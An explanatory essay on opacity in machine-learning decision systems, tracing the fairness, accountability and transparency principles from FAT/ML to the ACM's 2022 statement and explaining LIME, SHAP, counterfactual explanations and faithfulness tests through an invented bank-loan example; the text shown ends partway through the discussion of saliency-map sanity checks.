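# Fairness, accountability and transparency as answers to opaque machine learning, and the limits of explainable AI

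## What makes machine-learning systems opaque, and the principles written in response

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from past examples, where a programmer would once have written them by hand. Banks, employers, welfare offices and courts use it to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or bail. The people affected often cannot find out how the software reached its result, and sometimes the staff who run it cannot either. In response, computer scientists began demanding in about 2014 that such systems be fair, accountable and transparent, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, published principles based on these demands. Explainable AI (XAI), a family of methods meant to make a model's workings or individual outputs understandable to people, became the best-known attempt to meet them.

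An explanation of a model's decision has to meet several conditions before it is useful. Someone has to produce it, and it has to describe what the model actually did. If the model discriminates, the explanation should reveal that. An official who reads it has to make a better decision because of it, and the person the decision went against has to be able to use it to get a mistake corrected.

### One loan application

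In an invented example, a woman asks her bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. The bank has records of 50,000 earlier loans, which show what each borrower earned and owed, how long they had held their job, where they lived, and whether they repaid. These records are the training data. The facts about each borrower are the inputs, and repayment or default is the outcome the bank wants to predict. A training program starts with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers. It computes a prediction for each past borrower, compares it with what that borrower did, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many times. The formula with its final numbers is the model.

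When the woman applies for a loan, the bank's software runs her inputs through the model, which estimates a 27 per cent chance that she will default. The bank refuses anyone above 20 per cent, so it refuses her. A manager in the risk department, not the training process, set that threshold by weighing lost interest against bad debts. If the threshold were 30 per cent, she would get the loan. The bank's refusal therefore depends on her own figures, on how 50,000 strangers behaved, and on the manager's decision.

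A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. For example, one bank may use a weighted sum that subtracts a set number of points for each missed payment, which a clerk could redo by hand. Another bank may use a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The network combines an applicant's income with the rest of her data in thousands of intermediate sums, so no single number corresponds to a reason for the decision.

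### Where the opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people with a stake in it cannot know how it reaches its outputs. *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) separates three sources of opacity. A bank that uses a neural network to assess loan applicants could be opaque in all three ways. The first is secrecy, where the bank keeps its formula from competitors or from applicants who might game it. The second is lack of expertise, because most customers would not understand the code even if the bank released it. The third is the scale and form of the model. An engineer with full access can read every number in the network and still be unable to say why it accepted or rejected a particular applicant, because training fitted those numbers to the data without regard for how people reason.

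These sources of opacity affect different people, and Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks the reasons for a decision. In shallow opacity, a bank declines a credit card application without giving reasons, although it could find them out. This requires no machine learning, because the party with the power has simply decided not to tell. In standard opacity, the bank's own analysts do not know the reasons either, and in deep opacity no expert could know them. Müller adds that a rejected applicant who asks "why?" wants a good reason for the result as well as its causes. If the bank accurately reported that her postcode pushed her score past the threshold, she would still ask what right it had to use her postcode.

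Five years after its first attempt at the subject, the ACM published a longer list of causes. Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022), in *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, name five factors that can make a system opaque:

- informational: the developer uses people's data without their knowledge or consent;
- technical: the algorithm does not lend itself to easy interpretation;
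- economic: transparency may cost too much;
- competitive: transparency may give away trade secrets or let people manipulate the system;
- social: showing the inputs may violate someone's privacy.

Explanation methods address the technical factor but do very little about the others. If the bank bought data about the applicant without telling her, she lacks notice, and an analysis of the model won't provide it unless the bank passes it on. Software that generates explanations cheaply may ease the economic factor a bit. Explanations can worsen the competitive and social factors, because every informative explanation discloses something that the bank wanted to hide or that another customer wanted kept private. The lack of expertise that Burrell describes is not among the five factors, perhaps because the drafters were writing for computing professionals. A plain-language explanation might help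 with it, but so might an adviser who knows how credit scoring works.

So much of this opacity is someone's choice, which someone else could overrule. The earliest documents in the field reflect this better than the field's later reputation suggests.

### From a workshop to nine principles

In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas invited researchers to a workshop on 12 December 2014 that became known as FAT/ML. They were responding to a review of big data from the same year, in which the White House had warned that data-driven decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it and had written of an "impenetrable set of algorithms". NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that hosted the workshop, listed the organisers' questions. Only one, whether one can design models that are expressive and still easy to interpret, was about making models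 that people can understand. The others were how a model can classify accurately without discriminatory bias, what a formal definition of fairness would look like, whether a model stays accurate once the public can see which signals it relies on, and whether there are practical ways to test an existing model for compliance with a policy.

Thirteen people, most of them academics, wrote the workshop's own set of principles. In *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues give developers and product managers five voluntary principles: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Under responsibility, they rule out "the algorithm did it" as an excuse. Under explainability, they ask builders to explain both the decision and the data behind it to users in non-technical terms. To put the principles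 into practice, builders would write a Social Impact Statement at the design stage, revisit it before and after launch, and publish it when the system goes live. For the bank, this would mean naming a person who answers for the model's social effects, checking a random sample of the data by hand and reporting the error rate, measuring error rates separately for different groups of applicants, and letting outsiders send test cases to the model.

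The ACM US Public Policy Council's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) addresses a wider audience and sets out seven principles: awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Everyone involved, from owners to users, should know that bias is possible. Regulators should encourage ways for people to question decisions and obtain redress. Institutions should be accountable for the decisions of the algorithms they use and routinely test for discriminatory harm. Builders should document how they gathered the training data. The council also calls for models, data and decisions to be recorded for auditing, but does not specify who should record them. It only encourages explanations, whether of the general procedure or of a single decision, with particular emphasis on public policy.

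ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) reported a joint statement with European colleagues on 25 May of that year. Stuart Shapiro, who chaired the US council, conceded in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) that following the principles could not guarantee unbiased outputs. Matthews (2020), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, explained that they were meant to enable human oversight, so that people could inspect a system and compare it with specific ethical standards, which the principles did not state. Simson Garfinkel, who co-chaired the ACM's working group with Matthews, wrote in American Scientist in late 2017 that the public had no right to inspect these algorithms or their training data, even when government was the customer, and that people often had no right to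 appeal a mistake.

Meanwhile, the workshop had grown into a conference. The first meeting under the name FAT* took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, with more than 450 attendees expected. The programme included lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. The conference joined the ACM in 2019 and took the name ACM FAccT straight after the 2020 meeting.

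The ACM's US and European policy committees jointly produced its second statement, dated 18 October 2022 (ACM, 2022). The first of its nine principles is legitimacy and competency, and the last is limiting environmental impacts. The principles in between keep much of the 2017 text, with changes in wording.

| Subject | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Encouraged, from "systems and institutions" | Encouraged, from managers, who must not confuse it with after-the-fact rationalisation |
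| Accountability | Institutions answer for decisions even where a detailed explanation is not feasible | Public and private bodies do so too, and for the entire system as deployed |
| Trade secrets, privacy, gaming | Can justify restricting access to qualified and authorised people | Can justify restricting access, but not limits on third-party scrutiny |
| Testing | Institutions test, and preferably publish the results | Independent verification should be compulsory for systems with critical impact on life and well-being |
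| Purpose of the system | No principle | Designers need authorisation, a scientific basis and social legitimacy |

The 2022 text holds an organisation responsible even when it cannot explain its algorithm, a rule the council had already written in nearly the same words in 2017. Under this rule, if the bank's refusal was wrongful, the bank is responsible for it even if its neural network is too complicated to explain.

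The attitude to explanations did change. In 2017 the council treated them as simply good. By 2022 Baeza-Yates and Matthews were distinguishing them from rationalisations "that do not reflect the evidence or the decision-making process". They thought an incorrect explanation might in some contexts be worse than none, and gave the medical example of a symptom that may belong to many possible illnesses. They also wrote that transparency "should not be used to legitimize a system" or to shift responsibility on to others. Giving the applicant four reasons for a refusal does not make it fair or relieve the bank of responsibility for it.

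The demand for explanation did not get firmer in those five years. Managers "are encouraged" to explain, just as institutions were before, whereas policymakers should mandate audit trails, the records that let someone later reconstruct what a system did. None of this is binding. The drafters call their principles "inspirational" and leave liability to law and public policy.

### Why explanation took the lead

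Explanation was only one principle in successive lists of five, seven and nine. It drew the most attention partly because of a journalistic investigation into a risk score, although closer inspection showed that the score did not need explainable AI.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts and prisons use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and reported that black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, disputed this, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the scores are equally accurate for both groups. The reporters could not inspect the calculation to see what caused the difference, because Northpointe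 kept it proprietary and told them only which kinds of factor went into the score, such as education and employment.

One of their cases involved Paul Zilly, who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, called them about as bad as they could be, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Zilly first heard of his scores at that hearing. On appeal, the tool's inventor testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months, saying that without COMPAS he would probably have given that sentence originally.

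*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) points out that COMPAS came from years of sociological study and does not belong among modern machine-learning methods. It nevertheless became the usual example of a machine-learning black box. According to its documentation, COMPAS computes a weighted sum of two age variables and a handful of subscales, which are based on 137 questionnaire items. Anyone with the weights could do the arithmetic. Its opacity is therefore Burrell's first kind, secrecy, which can be remedied by publishing the model.

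To show the harm secrecy does, Rudin and colleagues tested the documentation's claim that the score depends on age in a straight line. Only two inputs can lower the score, the defendant's present age and age at first arrest. At any given age, then, the lowest score should belong to someone with no earlier record, and if the documentation is right, those lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. The line they found was bent, with the general score falling by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 a year from there to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. This inference rests on assumptions about the rest of the formula, and the researchers had no data for two of the five subscales. They admit that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction, which itself illustrates the problem with secrecy. ProPublica's reporters had relied on the straight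 line in one of their own tests, so an error in the documentation may have caused a flaw in the best-known public criticism of the tool.

The same researchers conclude that where an interpretable model predicts as well as an opaque one, there is no need to use the opaque model and then explain it. This conclusion conflicts with much of what followed. Several teams had shown that interpretable models built on little more than age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as well as black boxes do, and such a model is simple enough for a judge to memorise.

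The US military's research agency, DARPA, started from the opposite assumption. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. They illustrate it with a graph on which deep learning scores highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the reverse. The graph shows the supposed trade-off but does not plot measurements. The recidivism results are one counterexample, and Baeza-Yates and Matthews also hold that no trade-off exists in many cases. Still, much of DARPA's work involved images and video, for which nobody had a model that a person could memorise, so the assumption was a reasonable one to fund research on.

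DARPA launched its four-year explainable AI programme in May 2017. It wanted AI systems that can explain their rationale to users, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams built such systems by changing neural networks to learn more explainable features, developing models that are interpretable from the start, or experimenting on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions that a user should be able to answer, including when the system fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. The programme was to judge explanations by their effects on users' satisfaction, mental models (users' own pictures of how the system works),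 task performance and appropriateness of trust.

That standard is far more demanding than producing some text about the model, and DARPA tested explanations on large numbers of people. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) reports on studies with about 12,700 participants, who preferred systems that explained their decisions. Their performance improved only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting explanations could also hold them back. The preference alone is weak evidence of anything. A later experiment with a chess-teaching assistant, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), supports the view that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness. One of DARPA's own teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, reports in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that people form "fantastically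 wrong" pictures of how an AI system works and do not easily give them up.

The users DARPA had in mind were intelligence analysts deciding which machine-flagged items to pursue and operators sending autonomous vehicles on missions. Such people work with the system every day and want to know when to rely on it. The loan applicant encounters the system once, did not choose it, and wants to know whether the bank treated her properly. European law renewed attention to people in her position. The European Union agreed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, to take effect in May 2018, and a dispute began at once over whether and how far it contains a "right to explanation". Müller still treats the question as open. By 2018, lawyers, soldiers and civil-rights reporters were all asking for different kinds of explanation.

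### A monstrous system that passes

The first thorough objection to the whole programme was a satire, *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019). It is written as a report on the researchers' collaboration with Logan-Nolan Industries, a fictional company that turns old people into nutritious slurry. The company has run short of volunteers, so it has automated recruitment. An algorithm searches social-media and communications data for people with few social ties, a computer-vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. Members of the public have reacted badly, so the researchers offer to make the system fair, accountable and transparent.

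The engineers begin with fairness, testing the algorithm on 900 photographs. It selects 44.6 per cent of white cisgender men but only 1.1 per cent of white non-binary people, which is discriminatory. The engineers add data from 3,000 more people, chiefly women, transgender people and people of colour. Every group now has a selection rate between 41 and 57 per cent. The system has become fair by killing far more people from the other groups, while the rate for white cisgender men is unchanged.

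For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object and connects anyone who does to a human operator who can reverse the decision. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards, and if they win, they may have another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the company discloses more than real lenders do. The drone recites every variable the algorithm used, down to the number of birthday cards received, and the person's score on each. The company also sets up a website where anyone can upload a photograph and try the model, and it waives its right to sue outside auditors.

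Keyes and colleagues use satire to argue that the three principles treat harm as a failure of implementation, to be repaired with better data, an appeals form or a disclosure, and so never address whether anyone should build the system. They also argue that researchers who work with companies on such repairs lend the product scientific credibility. This charge had some basis, since the field's first conference had taken money from Google and Facebook.

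A defender of the principles can reply that they were never meant to do this job. On Matthews's account, they open a system to inspection, and the people who inspect it bring their own ethics. The reply has some merit, since the slurry company's disclosures make clear what it does. But in the satire, the executives are delighted with the free publicity, and the openness changes nothing because no one who learns the truth has the power to stop the drones.

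The ACM's 2022 legitimacy principle is a better answer, whether or not its drafters had the satire in mind. Before building a system, designers need explicit authorisation and a scientific basis for its intended use, and the people it affects must widely regard the designers as socially legitimate. Legal and ethical assessments must also confirm that the risks are proportional to the problem. A footnote gives software that infers personality from faces as a real example of a system that should not go ahead. Logan-Nolan Industries fails this test because its own focus groups hated the idea, and rebalancing the data would not change that.

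It is unclear how much the principle would stop in practice. The organisation that wants the system also runs the process for deciding whether to have it, and "widely regarded" lets a majority approve of what happens to a minority. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger et al., 2026), a sequel that two of the original satirists wrote with new co-authors, returns to this weakness. It satirises attempts to fit language models to the values of different communities. In it, a company surveys 32 communities on whom they would like to see mulched and closely matches each community's preferences. By its own measure, the system respects human values very well, but the elderly, immigrants and dissidents, who are also stakeholders, are outvoted.

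The question of legitimacy is less sensational for bank loans, but harder to settle. Most applicants probably accept that a lender may estimate the risk of default. Fewer might accept the use of their phone records or their friends' debts to do it, and under the ACM's principle it is largely up to the lender to find out whether they do.

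## How explanations of a model's decision are produced

Suppose the bank in the invented example uses a neural network, and the woman asks why it refused her. Nobody can find the reason by inspecting the network, but the bank can run a separate program that probes it and produces an account of the decision afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which give each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Another method produces a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

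To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the bank converts its estimate of default risk into an approval score between 0 and 1. Her 27 per cent risk becomes a score of 0.10, and the bank's limit of 20 per cent becomes a pass mark of 0.40. Everything in her application stays fixed except her income and her postcode. A network cannot run with an input left blank, so to estimate her score without one of these facts, the program substitutes other applicants' values for it, one after another, and averages the results. The average score is 0.50 with neither of her own values, 0.30 with only her income, 0.40 with only her postcode, and 0.10 with both.

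### LIME

No simple formula reproduces a neural network everywhere, but one might imitate it fairly well for applications that resemble hers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Make many variants of her application, each keeping some of her facts and removing others.
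2. Run every variant through the network and record the score.
3. Weight each variant by how close it is to her real application.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the recorded scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Written as a formula, the program looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

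Here $x$ is her application, $f$ is the network, and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple formulas. Each variant $z$ is also written as $z'$, a row with a one for each fact it keeps and a zero for each it drops. $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the squared differences between the network's scores and the simple formula's, each weighted by its closeness $\pi_x(z)$. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of inputs in the formula.

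With two facts there are only four variants. Her real application gets a weight of 1, the variants that replace one fact get 0.5 each, and the variant that replaces both gets 0.25. The best-fitting formula starts at 0.544, subtracts 0.267 for her income and subtracts 0.167 for her postcode. It gives her about 0.11, while the network gives 0.10. If the weights fall faster, to 0.1 and 0.01, the coefficients become -0.29 and -0.19. Income counts for more in both cases, but the sizes of the coefficients depend on how quickly the weights fall, which whoever runs LIME has to choose.

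What it means to "remove" a fact also depends on the type of data. Ribeiro and colleagues developed the method for text, where the program deletes words, and for images, where it greys out patches. A loan form has no equally obvious way to blank out a fact, and borrowing values from other applicants is one reasonable substitute among several.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model, so anyone who can submit inputs and see the outputs can use it, though they need many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues timed it with 5,000 variants per explanation. Explaining a prediction from a random forest, a model that combined the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from a large image network took around ten minutes. The bank can easily submit that many queries, but a customer who may apply only once cannot.

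The result shows only which facts the score is most sensitive to for applications like hers. If the network's behaviour is highly irregular even close to her case, no weighted sum will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the sum fits the network's behaviour on the variants, then showing the user that measurement along with the explanation.

### Shapley values and SHAP

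Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were guesswork. They replaced the weights with a rule from game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the players are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the difference between her score and the score the program starts from, here a fall of 0.40, from 0.50 to 0.10.

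Imagine the program learning her facts one at a time. If it learns her income first, the score drops from 0.50 to 0.30, and her postcode then takes it from 0.30 to 0.10. If it learns her postcode first, the score drops from 0.50 to 0.40, and her income takes it from 0.40 to 0.10. Her income thus costs her 0.20 in one order and 0.30 in the other. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

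$F$ is the full set of facts, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out fact $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the program has only the facts in $S$. The square bracket is the change that fact $i$ makes when it joins the group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before it. With two facts, each fraction is one half:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0.30-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.10-0.40)=-0.25$$

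$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12(0.40-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.10-0.30)=-0.15$$

The two values add up to -0.40, the whole of the drop.

The order matters because the facts interact. A low income counts against her more in her postcode than it would elsewhere, and one number per fact doesn't show this. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) offers a version that reports interactions separately. In this example it would assign -0.20 to income, -0.10 to postcode and -0.10 to the combination. A customer might find that more informative, but with 30 inputs there are 435 pairs to list.

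Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a theorem that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only this one has three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the model's output, which LIME's total of 0.11 did not match. A fact missing from the case gets a contribution of zero. And if the model changes so that a fact adds at least as much to the score as before, whatever the other facts are, the contribution assigned to it does not go down. They also showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if it gives the variants a particular set of weights, and they call this version Kernel SHAP. For the refused applicant, those weights force the fitted formula to match the network at both 0.50 and 0.10, and the coefficients are -0.25 and -0.15.

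Calculating Shapley values exactly can take a lot of computation because each extra input doubles the number of groups, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of groups, using only queries to the model and a set of other applicants' data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm for models made of decision trees, but it needs access to the trees, which usually only the model's owner has.

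### The comparison behind the numbers

The starting score of 0.50 came from averaging over all applicants. Suppose the bank instead compares her only with people who have the same income, and their postcodes are spread like everyone else's. The starting score is now 0.30. Learning her income no longer changes the score, so income gets 0 and postcode gets -0.20. The network and the applicant are the same as before, but the main reason given for the refusal has changed from her income to her address.

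The choice of comparison group can also determine whether there is anything to explain. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) examines this with a German credit dataset, in which the average predicted chance of success was 0.70. The dataset's 189 borderline applicants had predictions between 0.70 and 0.74, so they had no shortfall for Shapley values to divide when compared with the average, but they did when compared with the top quarter, who scored 0.76 or more. For one of them, called Ruth, the individual contributions looked much the same under both comparisons, and the important change was in the starting point.

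American credit regulators faced the same problem long before SHAP. Lenders must give a refused applicant the main reasons. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that official guidance from 1985 suggests two ways to find these reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes attributions should state the comparison they used.

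Correlated inputs, such as income and postcode in real loan records, cause a further difficulty. When the program has the woman's income but not her postcode, it could use postcodes from all applicants, which gives marginal Shapley values, or only from applicants with similar incomes, which gives conditional Shapley values.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example of the difference, which can be adapted to loans. A model uses only income, scoring high earners 1 and low earners 0. In the bank's town, all the high earners live north of the river and all the low earners live south of it, with half the applicants on each side. A low earner from the south scores 0 against an average of 0.5. If the program borrows missing values from all applicants, income gets -0.5 and postcode gets 0. If it borrows only from applicants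 who match her on the known features, her postcode reveals her income, so each gets -0.25, even though the model never uses the postcode.

Janzing and colleagues therefore favour marginal values. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values. To make the calculation manageable, however, they assumed that the inputs were independent, which amounts to computing marginal values. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal values in the first place.

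Marginal Shapley values also have a drawback, because computing them means running the model on people who do not exist, such as low earners from north of the river, and no training data constrain its output for them. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious fault, but finds conditional values no easier to compute, because they first require a model of how all the inputs are related.

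Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed by the test's design, because changing an input that the model does not use cannot change its output. Their other test used genetic data from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 because they spread credit among genes that vary together, and the model had used only some of those genes.

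A refused applicant is asking about this bank's model, so marginal values suit her better. But the theorem doesn't determine which values to use, because it gives a unique way to divide the drop only after someone has defined the score for missing facts, and people define it in several ways. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that these definitions give such different results that the uniqueness claim loses its meaning.

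### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how to divide up 0.40. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling applicants what would have changed the decision. In their example, the lender tells a refused applicant that his income was £30,000 and that he would have received the loan if it had been £45,000.

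To find such a statement, they turn training around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the numbers in the model. Here the program holds the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's data until the score reaches the target:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The altered application is $x'$, and the target $y'$ is the pass mark of 0.40. The first term measures how far the altered application's score is from the target, and $d(x,x')$ measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The program raises $\lambda$, the penalty for missing the target, until the score is close enough.

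The answer then depends on how distance is measured, because euros and years have no common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a borrower's value and the median, and adding up the results. This measure tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which makes the answer easier to read.

Suppose the woman would pass with another 9,000 euros a year, with six more years in her job, or with half of each. If the typical gaps are 6,000 euros and three years, the distances are 1.5, 2 and 1.75, so the program reports the extra income. If the bank's customers had more similar incomes, with a typical gap of 4,000 euros, the distances would be 2.25, 2 and 2.125, and the program would report the extra years in her job.

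Wachter and colleagues found a cruder version of this in data on law students. They trained a small network to predict first-year grades and calculated what each student would need for an average prediction. One student had a college grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-test score of 18.3. With an unscaled distance, the result included a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. With the scaled distance, her grade average stayed the same and her test score rose to 34.9.

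The search usually has several answers, even for a fixed distance. It can settle on different ones from different starting points, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied set. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) presents DiCE, a program that builds such a set and favours changes that are feasible for the person. *Rational Shapley Values* objects that a short list artificially narrows the choice for someone like Ruth, while a long one overwhelms her. Barocas and colleagues add that whoever shortens the list has power over her, and that a business may use that power in its own interest.

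The "black box" in Wachter and colleagues' title stays closed to the customer, who doesn't need to know anything about the network. The bank still needs access to the network, because the search uses the same optimisation software as training, and that software has to calculate how the score responds to small changes in each input. Someone who can only submit queries would need another search method.

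### What the explanations leave out

Barocas and colleagues use income and length of employment to show how a correct counterfactual can mislead. In the example above, earning 9,000 euros more raises the woman's score as much as six more years in her job, so each year is worth 1,500 euros. The advice to earn 9,000 more is right only if nothing else changes. If she has been in her job for two years and moves to a better-paid one, she loses those years and needs a rise of 12,000 euros. If she stays and waits two years for a promotion, a rise of 6,000 is enough.

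Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal relations out of their counterfactual explanations. They thought accurate causal models were too hard to build and explain, and they wanted to help people spot errors in their data. If a bank had typed a loan applicant's income wrongly, a counterfactual about income would show her which entry to check. She would not need to know how people come to earn more to find the error.

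Feature attributions don't identify causes in the world either. Janzing and colleagues stress that the only causal relation involved is that the inputs cause the program's output. The -0.15 for her postcode does not mean that living there makes people default.

The three methods also don't address whether the bank should use postcodes at all, which Müller's rejected applicant would still be asking. Every formula above takes the function $f$ as given. If the bank had trained its network to predict profit from late fees instead of repayment, LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual search would run the same way and return results in the same form. The customer could not tell from those results what the bank had set out to predict.

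The program also keeps the pass mark fixed. It varies only facts about the woman, so it will never report that a more lenient pass mark would also have got her the loan. Counterfactual explanations therefore present the refusal as something for the applicant to change.

### Who gets the most use out of them

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) recommend counterfactuals for the people a decision affects and the staff who act on it, and methods such as LIME and SHAP for developers and auditors. This seems about right, because a list of each input's contribution is most useful to someone who knows how the inputs should affect the decision, and a counterfactual doesn't require that knowledge. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied how organisations used explanations and found that most served engineers who were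 debugging the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed how explanations might help engineers notice when test accuracy favours the worse model. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on test data. LIME's explanations listed words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On new web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test, at 88.6 per cent, but reached 69 per cent on the web pages.

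Their better-known example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, is weaker evidence. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 hand-picked photographs to see whether people would notice. Before seeing explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and afterwards 25 did.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues used SHAP to divide a model's errors, rather than its predictions, among its inputs, so that they could see which input was making the model worse at any given time. The model predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They had records of 147,000 procedures, and they trained the model on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years as if the hospital were using it. They first tested the method by swapping the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but a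 chart of one room's contribution to the error showed when it began. They also found a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately.

The chart for general anaesthesia then showed a spike that they had not caused. It came from an undiscovered, temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic medical records that had affected some of the procedures. Because this was a replay of old data, the finding came too late to help with scheduling. The attribution was still useful because it identified one input out of 2,185, and the researchers could check the records to see whether something was wrong with it. The woman at the bank would get the same kind of number, but she has no access to the records or the network, and no authority to correct either.

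## How faithful explanations are to the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. In the invented example, the bank tells the woman that her income lowered her score by 0.25 and her postcode lowered it by 0.15. Neither she nor the bank's analysts can check those numbers by reading the network, so researchers have had to test faithfulness indirectly.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model calculates them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a rule based on race alone could match most of the predictions, but it would misdescribe the calculation, which doesn't use race. Rudin, who also worked on the reconstruction of COMPAS,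 thinks ProPublica's reporters made this mistake when they fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that the tool itself depended on race.

### Scrambling the model

For images, feature attributions are usually saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map describes what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights (its adjustable numbers) with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left.

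Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed a great deal. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model, produced very similar pictures. A third method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized. The signs, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, no longer bore any relation to the original ones, but someone judging by eye could easily have missed this.

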